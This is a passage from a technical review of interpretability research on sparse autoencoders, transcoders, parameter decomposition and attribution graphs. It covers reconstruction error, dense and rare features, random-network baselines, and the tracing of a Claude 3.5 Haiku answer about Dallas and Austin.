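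*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder mismatch between variance explained and loss in Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. Allowing 160 active latents instead of 80 hardly changed the variance explained, but generally brought the model's loss closer to normal. Reconstructions of the running total in layers 2 to 4 also raised the loss much more than those in the first two layers, although the variance explained was substantial throughout. The two measures agree better when the design stays fixed. As Gao's team enlarged their dictionaries at constant sparsity, the rise in loss followed a smooth power law in the reconstruction error.

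Recent scores for loss recovered are very high. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 98.8 to 99.7 per cent for one set of autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B. But these autoencoders used about 1,400 to 2,000 latents per token, and the model's activation vectors have only 2,304 dimensions. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions. The score is also a poor measure of the latents themselves. Increasing the training data from 5 million to 500 million tokens raised the score only from 99.5 to 99.7 per cent, while the measured rate of absorption rose from 10 to 21 per cent.

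Transcoders use sparse latents, as autoencoders do, but predict a neuron block's output from its input. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two methods on a network in which every block's output is exactly a sparse sum of known directions. Both had 8,192 latents, one for each true direction, and transcoders did better on every metric at every setting. This is surprising because autoencoders have the easier task of copying their input. A correct dictionary existed for the autoencoder to learn, so an autoencoder's error doesn't prove that no complete sparse code exists.

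### Would a larger dictionary be enough?

Gao's team fitted a formula to their GPT-4 autoencoders in 2024. For n latents, of which k are active on each token, the share of variance left unexplained is

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't contain n, so it remains however many latents there are. Putting numbers into the formula gives:

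| Latents | 32 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 42% | 34% |
| 16 million | 30% | 23% |
| 1 billion | 25% | 20% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% |

The last two rows are extrapolated from the fitted curve, far beyond any dictionary the team trained. The team hadn't expected a permanent remainder, but including one made the curve fit substantially better. They suggested that activation vectors might contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, plain noise.

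### Splitting the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, took up this suggestion by studying the error itself. (Engels also led the work on weekday circles, while this Smith is Logan Smith, not the critic of the strong feature hypothesis.) They examined autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For each one, they looked for the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation vector:

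a − â = Ba + remainder

Ba is the linear error, and the remainder is the nonlinear error. A feature missing from the dictionary should show up in the linear error. If its direction is f and its strength is c, the total error contains cf on every input, and a matrix can compute c with a dot product and multiply it by f.

Nonlinear error can arise even when the network represents a feature linearly, as a direction in its activations. Suppose a latent stays at zero until its feature reaches a strength of 0.5 and reproduces the feature exactly from there on. The error is 0.4 when the strength is 0.4, and 0 when the strength is 0.6. No matrix can map the activations to the error in both cases.

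Depending on the autoencoder, the linear part accounted for between 15 and 72 per cent of the variation in the error. The error's size was easier to predict than its direction, and a linear probe explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in its squared length. Larger and smaller autoencoders did badly on mostly the same tokens. The reconstructions were about 10 per cent too short, which could explain only part of the linear error. If shortness were the only cause, Ba would point the same way as a, but the cosine between them was only about 0.5.

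In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed at roughly the same share of the total variance as dictionaries grew, provided that the number of active latents stayed the same. For example (the figures are invented), a small dictionary might leave 30 per cent of the variance unexplained, with 15 per cent linear error and 15 per cent nonlinear. A larger one might leave 20 per cent unexplained, with 5 per cent linear and 15 per cent nonlinear, so all the improvement comes from the linear error. Engels and colleagues infer that most features still to be found lie in the linear error. In some other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat, though there were too few autoencoders to be sure.

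They checked the split between linear and nonlinear error by training a new autoencoder on each part, and found small differences. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error left 59 per cent of that error's variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear error, and its latents scored about five points lower on interpretability.

Another check tested how well a linear probe could predict the squared length of each part. If features have perpendicular directions fᵢ and each is either off or on at a fixed strength sᵢ, the squared length of their sum is the total of sᵢ² over the active features. The dot product of that sum with the fixed vector Σ sᵢfᵢ, taken over all features, gives the same number, so a linear probe can predict the squared length perfectly. Prediction was nearly perfect for whole activation vectors, which supports the view that they are sums of linear features.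 It was noticeably worse for the nonlinear error, which therefore looks less like a sum of undiscovered features.

### What could the missing part be?

The error has at least five possible explanations, and they lead to different predictions about what would reduce it and what would happen if researchers put the missing activity back.

| Explanation | More latents, same number active | A few always-active directions added | Missing part restored |
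|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | No change | No change | No change in loss |
| Dense features | Little change | Error shrinks | Loss falls on most text |
| Curves | Error shrinks as latents cover them | Little change | Loss falls where the curves matter |
| Computation without features | No change | No change | Loss falls |
| Rare features | Error shrinks slowly | No change | Loss falls on rare topics |

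Of the possible explanations for the reconstruction error, noise has the least support. Engels and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B with the reconstruction plus only the linear part of the error, and then with the reconstruction plus only the nonlinear part. Adding each part lowered the loss roughly in proportion to its size, so neither can be mostly noise, though both may contain some. They also describe Gurnee's finding that reconstruction errors raise the loss more than random changes of the same length. Later researchers found that this gap disappeared when the random changes were made in the direction of the difference between two real activation vectors. The errors therefore seem to raise the loss about as much as ordinary variation of the same size.

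Near the end of a language model, part of the activation vector lies in directions that barely change any token's score directly but can still affect the output. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed one such direction from Gemma 2 2B, and the model's predictions became more confident. This seems to happen because a normalisation step rescales each vector according to its length. Dividing (3, 4) by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), but if we remove the 4 first, the other number becomes 1 instead of 0.6. When the team held the rescaling fixed, most of the effect disappeared. A dictionary that left out such a direction would change the model's confidence even if it reproduced everything else.

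Dense features are active on a large share of tokens. Limiting the number of active latents makes an autoencoder less likely to learn them, because a feature active on 30 per cent of tokens uses as much of the limit as 300 features each active on one token in a thousand. Sun's team studied latents that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Some track position in a sentence or paragraph, some track part of speech, and some make next tokens that begin with a particular letter more likely. When the team removed the subspace of these latents from the activation vectors and trained a new autoencoder, hardly any dense latents appeared. Removing the subspace of an equal number of other latents didn't have this effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the network.

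However, autoencoders did find these dense features, which shows that such features exist but not that others they missed make up the error. The large linear error is indirect evidence for missed dense features, because it suggests that autoencoders neglect whole subspaces. Engels' team propose adding a small set of directions with no sparsity limit, which should remove much of the linear error if dense features are responsible. The remainder in Gao's formula also falls when more latents can be active, but we would expect that under most of the other explanations too.

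Curved representations, such as the weekday circle, could make dictionaries grow without finding anything new. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on points around a circle can slightly lower their training loss by using many latents, each covering a short arc. If only one latent is active at a time, 7 evenly spaced latents leave about 6 per cent of the variance unexplained, 14 leave 1.7 per cent and 28 leave 0.4 per cent. If two could be active at once, four latents, one for each end of two axes, would leave no error. The error from covering a circle with short arcs is nonlinear, because it depends on which latent is nearest, but it shrinks as the dictionary grows. The nonlinear error in the middle layers didn't shrink, so such curves probably aren't its main source.

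That constant nonlinear error is the best evidence that features don't describe some of the network's computation, a possibility that *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* leaves open. To test whether the autoencoder's encoder was instead too simple, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary and used a stronger algorithm to choose the latents for each input. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. The dictionary itself could still be wrong. Reconstructions of earlier parts of the network also predicted 4 to 14 per cent of the nonlinear error, so some of it is related to features found there.

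The network from *Sparse Transformer* could help settle this. Its blocks contain only sparse sums of known directions, so any nonlinear error there must come from the autoencoder. If the same analysis found as much nonlinear error in that network as in Gemma, the Gemma result would no longer be evidence of computation without features.

Some directions may also be features without having a fixed meaning. Sun's team found pairs of opposite latents in the middle layers that seemed to mark which of two current topics the text was about. In one passage a pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. The team pushed the model towards one latent of a pair and used another language model to judge which latent's examples the new text resembled. For the pairs that worked best, the judgement was unclear in 2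 to 5 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other passages. A dictionary can include such a direction, which then counts towards explained variance, but no single label describes what the direction does.

### Facts without latents

One reason to think dictionaries miss rare features is that models have information about things for which no latent has been found. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but they found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. Chris Olah extended the argument in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The dictionary had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Olah reasoned that if each neighbourhood has at least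 a hundred such places, the model has at least a hundred times more features than the 13 million found so far. He called these undiscovered rare features "dark matter", a term that later work on reconstruction error uses more broadly.

There is good evidence that larger dictionaries would find many more latents. Templeton's team looked for latents for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each. Whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept depended mainly on how often the concept's name occurred in the training data. The chance of having one passed 50 per cent when the name's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million working latents, and the other 65 per cent never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need around a billion working latents to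 have a 50 per cent chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

The network need not have a separate feature for every fact it can state. Templeton's team note that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. London has 32 boroughs, and five yes-or-no features have 32 combinations, so a model could in principle distinguish all the boroughs without a feature for any of them. A larger autoencoder might then learn a latent for each borough only because that lowers the sparsity penalty, as with red circles. The knowledge could also be stored in the weights and appear in the activation vectors only when a question requires it.

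The search could have missed some latents. For each concept, the team looked only at the five most active latents on the last token of a short prompt, and counted a match only if an automatically written description singled out the concept. A borough latent that ranked sixth, or had a vague description, would have counted as missing.

Rare features may also explain less of the missing variance than their number suggests. Templeton's team speculate that the pattern of frequencies is connected to Zipf's law, under which frequency is inversely proportional to rank. If feature frequencies followed this law exactly, the features ranked from 13 million to 1.3 billion would add only about 27 per cent to the number active on an average token. If the known features explain 65 per cent of the variance and every active feature contributes equally, a dictionary a hundred times larger would add about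 18 percentage points, roughly half of what is missing. On this crude estimate, Olah could be right about the number of features and much of the error would still need another explanation.

A more direct test would replace the real activation vectors with the autoencoder's output while asking the model about boroughs that have no latent. If the model still answered correctly, combinations of the existing latents would be carrying enough information, and the lack of a latent for each borough would not show that the reconstruction had left anything out. If it failed, researchers could restore the linear and nonlinear errors one at a time. If undiscovered features were the cause, we'd expect the model to recover with the linear error alone.

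## Are the features found in activations the ones the network computes with?

A dictionary could reconstruct every activation vector without error and still describe it in variables that the network never uses. Some interpretability researchers therefore distinguish features of the activations, which give the shortest description of the vectors at one layer, from features of the model, which give the simplest description of the whole computation. To look for features of the model, we could draw a graph with a point for every feature and a line wherever one feature helps to compute another, and then choose the features that need the fewest lines. An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns from the vectors of a single layer, so it finds the features of the model only if they happen to be the same as the features of the activations.

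### Patterns the network ignores

Activation vectors inherit patterns from the data, whether or not the network uses them. Suppose a network takes in two numbers and treats them as independent, but in all the data they lie on a complicated curve. The curve will appear in the activation vectors, and an autoencoder will use latents to represent segments of it. Looking at more layers may not help, because if a layer only rotates the plane, the curve remains. A transcoder that predicts the rotated points from the original ones would also divide the curve into segments.

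Even when the network uses a curve, it may divide the curve differently from the autoencoder. An autoencoder might cover a curve in ten dimensions with 500 latents, each for a short segment. Later layers might read only 100 directions, closely spaced where small differences affect the output and widely spaced elsewhere. The two sets would then have few directions in common. Combinations of features cause a similar problem, because the sparsity penalty favours a "red circle" latent whether later layers read colour and shape separately or together.

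A fourth problem comes from the way networks approximate functions. Suppose three neurons compute h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1) and h₃ = ReLU(x − 2), and the next layer computes h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃. This sum equals x² when x is a whole number from 0 to 3.

| x | Neurons (h₁, h₂, h₃) | h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 |

The next layer uses only the component of each vector along (1, 2, 2), but nothing in the middle column distinguishes that direction from others. An autoencoder trained on those vectors would probably return different ones.

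In a network this small, we could look at the output weights. But a larger layer might have 40,000 neurons and compute 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons. Each function would occupy ten dimensions, which overlap with those of other functions, and perhaps only one of its ten directions would matter to the next layer. Latents along the other nine would still fire on inputs related to the function, so they could look meaningful to someone reading those inputs.

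Gradients contain some of the missing information. In the small example, the gradient of the result with respect to the neurons is (1, 2, 2) on every input, so a method that analysed gradients as well as activations could find the right direction. Researchers who tried to train for sparsity on quantities of this kind found the training brittle.

### Does it matter if the units are wrong?

Interventions can catch some of these errors. If a latent reflects a curve that the network does not use, changing the latent should not change the output. Errors are harder to catch when the latent's direction is close to the right one. If it has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction that the network reads, adding it at strength 1 still raises the value the network reads by 0.8. We would notice the difference only if we knew exactly what the output should be, as we do in Othello but seldom do in language.

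Others reply that a translation into human concepts is useful even if the network divides things up differently. If we know how "red square" and "red circle" each affect later layers, we can work out the effect of "red". But the same defence would work for single neurons, since their activations describe a layer exactly and every feature is some combination of neurons. We would still have to find the combinations that matter, which is the whole task. The defence is stronger for latents, because a person can at least read a label such as "red square", while a neuron that responds to citations, HTTP requests and Korean text has no such label.

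These examples show that features of the activations can differ from features of the model, but not how often this happens in real networks. The researchers who devised them say they aren't a conclusive argument.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned no features, so training an autoencoder on one shows how much the autoencoder finds without them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with three random versions. One was the model before training. In the other two, they replaced the trained weights in each matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, but one of these versions kept the trained vectors for the input tokens.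 As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that its input contained no information about the text.

The latents were scored with a language model, which first described what each one responded to. It then looked at passages with some tokens marked and judged, from the description alone, whether the latent had fired on the marked tokens. For the network with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest networks, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. Measures of reconstruction, such as variance explained, were also broadly similar for trained and random networks. Loss recovered is not a useful comparison, because a random network predicts text badly with or without an autoencoder.

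The text itself may account for the similarity. Most words are rare, so the token vectors may already be sparse sums of features. If an input vector x equals Dz, where z is a list of strengths with few non-zero entries and D contains the directions, then multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the strengths are the same. Random layers with a ReLU don't preserve the sum exactly, but in small simulations their outputs still looked sparse, sometimes sparser than their inputs. An autoencoder can therefore find a clean latent for a particular word in a network that has learned nothing about that word.

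Another measure, entropy, did separate the networks. Heap and colleagues used it to calculate how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. Later layers of a trained model seem to have latents that respond to more than single words. But high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstract features, since the control had high entropy throughout.

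The result from Heap's team means that a good description of when a latent fires is poor evidence that the network learned to compute it. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in a trained network than in a random one. The overlap may also be specific to data like language. In earlier work with chess games, autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork isn't present as a rare token in the list of moves, so the network has to compute it.

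### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

The model's features might also not fit into any single dictionary, even if each is a direction. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, illustrates this with an imaginary language model that has features for 1,000 animals. Their directions all lie in a space of only 50 dimensions, each standing for an attribute such as size or furriness, so each animal is a fixed combination of attributes. Some circuits (groups of weights that do one job together) use the animal features, for instance to look up a fact about elephants, while others use the attributes, for instance to link furry animals to allergies. The size direction might also be used for houses and economies.

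Two attributes are enough to show the difficulty. Let size be (1, 0) and furriness (0, 1), and let the elephant direction be (0.8, −0.6), for a large animal with little fur. When the text mentions an elephant, the activation vector is (0.8, −0.6). We can write it as the elephant direction at strength 1, or as size at 0.8 plus furriness at −0.6. Each sum already gives the whole vector. If we put all three features into one dictionary with the strengths that the circuits read, the total is (1.6, −1.2), which is twice too large. The same happens with 1,000 animals and 50 attributes:

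Σ (animal strengths × directions) + Σ (attribute strengths × directions) = 2a(x)

Halving all the strengths would correct the sum, but then no strength in the dictionary would match the number a circuit reads. Choosing only one of the lists is no better, because the circuits that use the other list would look complicated.

| Dictionary | Main connections to a circuit that reads "elephant" | Main connections to a circuit that reads "size" |
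|---|---|---|
| 1,000 animals | 1 | up to 1,000 |
| 50 attributes | 50 | 1 |
| Both, at half strength | 51 | up to 1,001 |

With the animal dictionary, the size circuit connects to every animal, weighted by how large that animal is. With the attribute dictionary, the circuit for a single fact about elephants depends on fifty attributes. Both circuits are simple, but a researcher might not recognise this when they are described in these terms.

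Each circuit can still read its feature with a dot product. If an elephant's direction has length 1 and is spread over 50 attributes, the squares of its components add up to 1, so a typical component is 1/√50, or about 0.14. That is also the typical size of the dot product between two random directions in 50 dimensions. A circuit that reads "elephant" therefore gets 1 for an elephant and usually something within a few tenths of zero for a parrot. The largest reading from the other 999 animals would probably be only about 0.4, which a threshold can remove. The scheme fails when too many features are active together. Seven features that each add 0.14 to the reading would together add about 1, as much as the elephant itself.

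### Are only the attributes basic?

One objection is that this model has no real concept of an elephant. It can't represent an elephant separately from an elephant's attributes, so a small, furry, pink elephant without a trunk would be indistinguishable from a rabbit with the same attributes. On this view, "elephant" is just a common combination of attributes, like "red triangle", and a good dictionary should list only the attributes that vary independently.

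Further training could make the combination harder to define. Suppose the model learns which animal names score well in Scrabble and stores this as a new attribute. Older circuits would still read the old combination, while newer ones would read a combination that includes the Scrabble score, so there would be no separate "elephant" feature that both read.

Bushnaq replies that we can call the attributes basic, but that this doesn't help us understand the circuits that read animals. We could equally call neurons basic, since everything in a layer is a combination of them, and the description would be just as hard to follow. He also points out that the model can represent a tiny elephant by adding the "tiny" direction to the "elephant" direction, though the two readings then interfere with each other by about 0.14. He agrees that a good tool should keep the old and new directions apart in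 the Scrabble example, but directions can also shift during further training in a model that has a separate label for each animal.

Bushnaq suggests that giving the animals such labels wouldn't remove the problem. The model could use 100 dimensions, 50 for attributes and 50 for arbitrary labels, with each animal's direction containing some of both. This version of the argument seems weaker, and Bushnaq said he still needed to check it. A dictionary of 50 attributes and 1,000 labels would reconstruct the vector without counting anything twice, and each strength would match a number that some circuit could read. Only a circuit that read an animal's label and attributes together would still look complicated.

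The original example therefore depends on the animals having no independent labels. Whether real models contain such features is an empirical question, but Bushnaq guesses that they are common, because a language model consists of many circuits and there is no obvious reason for them all to use the same list of features.

### Why the most economical list doesn't settle it

The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues would not resolve this case. If each text mentions only one animal, the animal dictionary has one active feature per input, while the attribute dictionary may have fifty. No two animals share a direction, so the theorem's conditions hold and the 1,000 animals are the atoms. If texts mention up to three animals with freely varying strengths, the animal dictionary is still sparser, with three active features against fifty. But the circuit for allergies uses furriness, which is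 not in the animal dictionary.

Other texts may let the dictionary recover the attribute directions, but their strengths would still be wrong on texts about animals. If the model also uses the size direction for houses, then size sometimes appears without any animal, and the most economical dictionary would include a size latent alongside the animal latents. On a text about elephants, however, the elephant latent alone reconstructs the vector, so the size latent stays at zero while the size circuit reads 0.8. This looks just like the absorption of "begins with S" by the latent for "short".

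The theorem is about the shortest way to write down a set of vectors, not how the next layer uses them. A dictionary could therefore be unique, complete and stable across training runs without containing the features the network computes with.

### Rules that are written nowhere

Some of a network's abilities may not appear among its features, as Smith argues in his essay on the strong feature hypothesis, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A spreadsheet represents a number explicitly, in a cell. Dennett argued that a system can also act on information it represents only tacitly, meaning that it reliably behaves in accordance with a rule that no part of it states.

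A chess player choosing a legal move for a knight probably has some representation of the board in mind, but choosing a legal move on the imagined board is much the same problem as choosing one on the real board. The player might also look up a stored statement of how knights move, but then something has to apply the statement, and if that requires another stated rule, the explanation never ends. At some point there must be a mechanism that acts correctly without needing a further stated rule.

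A system may have no explicit representation of the reasons for a decision, even when the decision itself is easy to find. The chess program AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. We can read off the network's explicit estimate of a position. But if the program prefers one move to another because a search 200 moves deep gave it a better average result, there may be no variable that represents that reason. Smith doesn't expect to find a literal search like this in a language model's weights, and uses the example only to show that such systems are possible.

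The regress argument proves that some rules have to be tacit, but it doesn't show which ones or how many. A defender of the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis can accept it and reply that features are the variables of a computation, while the rules for transforming them are in the weights. In Othello-GPT, for example, the ownership of each disc is a feature, but the rule that a move must trap a disc might be present only in how later layers turn those features into predictions. If so, every variable could still be a direction, but a catalogue of features would not fully describe the network. This also weakens the proposal to check every feature for danger, since a model might consistently act towards a goal without having a direction for it.

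Finding an ordinary feature can also leave most of the computation unexplained. If we find a latent for Arabic text, we know that the network recognises Arabic, but not whether it uses only the letters or also the grammar. To find out, we have to look at the computation that produces the latent.

### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition starts from the computation. It splits the weights into components that each do one job, and we can then read off which directions each component takes its input from and writes its output to. Such components could cope with the animals and attributes. Suppose a weight matrix contains one component that reads "elephant" and writes u₁, and another that reads "size" and writes u₂:

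W = u₁ f_elephantᵀ + u₂ f_sizeᵀ

When the input is the elephant direction, the two components have coefficients of 1 and 0.8, so the output is u₁ + 0.8u₂. No part of the output is doubled, because the components add up to the weight matrix and neither has to reconstruct the activation vector.

The first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in 2025, and a more scalable version, stochastic parameter decomposition, followed that year. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun (Dan Braun, not the Braun who studied steering vectors) and colleagues (2026) developed a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). They report that the methods can recover known mechanisms from toy models, including mechanisms that span several neurons or layers, work on features in superposition, or need more than one dimension. In a small transformer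 trained on an artificial task, the stochastic version also found induction heads, which predict B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. Researchers have also applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small.

VPD approximates each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces u_c v_cᵀ. Each piece takes the dot product of its input with v_c and writes the result along u_c. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A second network, trained at the same time, assigns every piece an importance g_c between 0 and 1 at each token. The method then weakens the unimportant pieces, replacing the original matrix with

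W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ, where g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

A piece with importance 1 has to stay at full strength, while one with importance 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. Training looks for pieces and importances that meet four requirements:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- The network's output hardly changes for any permitted choice of the strengths m_c.
- As few pieces as possible are important at any one token.
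- Each piece is as simple as possible, which the method encourages by penalising pieces that are important too often.

Under the second requirement, pieces can count as important even when their effects cancel out. If one piece adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so a looser method could call both unimportant. But removing only one changes the score by 3, so VPD counts both as important. VPD can't test every combination of strengths, so it tries some at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible.

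This requirement should also discourage splitting one broad piece into many narrow ones. If only one of the narrow pieces were called important on each input, switching the others back on, which VPD permits, would make the output too large, much as the sum of animals and attributes was. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by varying the number of available pieces eightfold. The number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used more latents roughly in proportion to the number available.

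### What the pieces look like in a language model

Bushnaq's team decomposed all 24 weight matrices in the four layers of a language model with 67 million weights, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of 38,912 possible pieces, about 10,000 were in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token. Many had a clear role. For example, one attention layer detects phrases such as "it is" by combining a piece that responds to "it" with a piece that responds to forms of "to be". Pieces in attention layers were usually spread over several heads, which would explain why looking at one head at a time often fails. The team also used what they learned to edit by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions.

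Using only the important pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold the team chose. The same model had a loss in that range after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. The autoencoder on GPT-4 did about as well on this measure, but it replaced only one layer.

The requirement that unimportant pieces shouldn't matter was only partly met. The team measured the damage with KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ. A 20-step search for the most harmful combination raised it to 0.83, and a 160-step search raised it to 25, at which point the two sets of predictions had little in common. The team argue that complete robustness to such searches wouldn't necessarily be desirable. Some pieces also seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the dot product was strongly positive and another when it was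 strongly negative, so even these pieces aren't always the smallest meaningful parts.

Others have looked for ways to reduce the computation required. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a version that finds only the mechanisms involved in processing a chosen set of texts. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied a different approach to larger models. They decomposed all 72 weight matrices in the layers of GPT-2 small jointly, and single matrices in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion weights.

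### Are the components any more unique?

Without further requirements, a matrix can be split into components in many ways, just as an activation vector can be split into features. For example, the identity matrix, which leaves every point in a plane where it is, is the sum of a matrix that copies the horizontal part of the input and one that copies the vertical part. It is also the sum of two matrices that copy the parts along the two diagonals.

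We can choose between the two pairs by preferring the one that needs fewer pieces for each input, but the choice depends on the data. If every input lies on the horizontal or vertical axis, the first pair needs only one piece at a time and the second needs two. If every input lies on a diagonal, the reverse is true. If the inputs are scattered over the whole plane, both pairs need two pieces, so this criterion doesn't favour either. A decomposition that starts from the weights therefore still depends on the data, although its pieces must also reproduce the network's behaviour.

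The steady number of pieces in VPD is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the decomposition is unique, because two runs could use different pieces but the same number of them. Bushnaq's team describe components that meet all the requirements as strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, provided one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. They are also unsure whether their simplicity penalty is the best one.

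Cao and colleagues try to narrow the choice by tying each piece to a feature of the activations. They train a sparse autoencoder and the weight pieces together, and switch on each piece only when its own latent is active. They also train the pieces to reproduce their matrix's output, whereas VPD relies mainly on the network's final output. To compare the methods, they gave a language model four examples on which one piece was active and a fifth on which a different piece was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

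| Model | Cao's method | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 22% |

These figures come from one matrix in each model, and Cao's team ran VPD themselves, so the results may not show the method at its best. In Bushnaq's tests on the small model, VPD's pieces scored about as well as ordinary transcoders once Bushnaq's team ignored very low importances. The pieces Cao's team found also had effects that made sense. In GPT-2 small, they recovered parts of a known circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing one pair of pieces from an attention head largely stopped the head from attending to the repeated name.

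But tying the pieces to latents makes the method less useful for checking whether those latents are the model's own variables. In the animal example, a sparse autoencoder would tend to learn latents for individual animals, so a component that reads size would have to be switched on by the latents for elephants, rabbits and so on. That component would probably split into many pieces. Cao's method also drops VPD's requirement that unimportant pieces can stay on in any combination, which was designed to prevent such splitting.

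## What can imperfect features explain, predict and control?

Neither autoencoders nor parameter decomposition has produced units that researchers can confidently call the network's own variables. Imperfect units may still be useful for explanation, prediction or control. Explaining an answer means tracing the steps that led to it. Prediction means using the activations to work out, for example, whether a request is harmful. Control means changing what the model does. A unit can be good for one of these purposes and poor for another, so each purpose needs its own evidence.

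### Tracing one answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) tries to explain individual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

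To find out, the team built a replacement model, a copy of the network in which sparse latents do the work of the neuron blocks. The latents belong to a cross-layer transcoder. Each one reads the activation vector at a single layer and can contribute to the output of the neuron block there and in every later layer. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the lists of latent strengths in the first three layers, the estimated output of the third block is

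ŷ₃ = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + D₃z₃

where each D is a learned matrix of writing directions. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and measures how closely the replacement matches the original. For Haiku, the reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. In a smaller 18-layer model, where the error was about half as large, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because the team used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence.

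The researchers therefore correct the replacement separately for every prompt. At each layer and token, they add an error node, which is the difference between the neuron block's real output and the transcoder's estimate. They also make each attention head attend to the same tokens as in the original run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the original model's output on that prompt, but because the corrections guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

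With attention fixed, the influences on a latent add up. Each is the strength of an earlier latent multiplied by a weight. In an invented example, a "Texas" latent at strength 2 feeds a "say Austin" latent with weight 0.6, a "say a capital" latent at strength 1.5 feeds it with weight 0.4, and an error node adds 0.2. The total input is 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2, and the named latents account for 1.8 of it. An attribution graph has a line for each influence. Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines, so the researchers remove the least important parts and group latents with related meanings by hand.

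In the graph for the Dallas prompt, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, while latents for the word "capital" activate ones that promote the names of capitals. Both paths lead to latents that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use the two-step route and the shortcut at the same time.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the team then tested it on the real model. They had settled the labels and groups before these tests. They suppressed a group by setting its latents to a negative multiple of their usual strength.

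| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives words that aren't capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last test is the most convincing. The team found the California latents by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't have produced "Sacramento", so the answer must depend at least partly on an intermediate step that represents the state.

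These interventions test the direction of an effect better than its size. Latents never have negative strengths in normal use. In another experiment, the team had to activate latents at six times their usual strength to make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym. Some of the agreement inside the network is automatic, because the researchers hold activity at the edited values throughout the layers where they intervene. Changes in the model's final answer are not automatic in this way.

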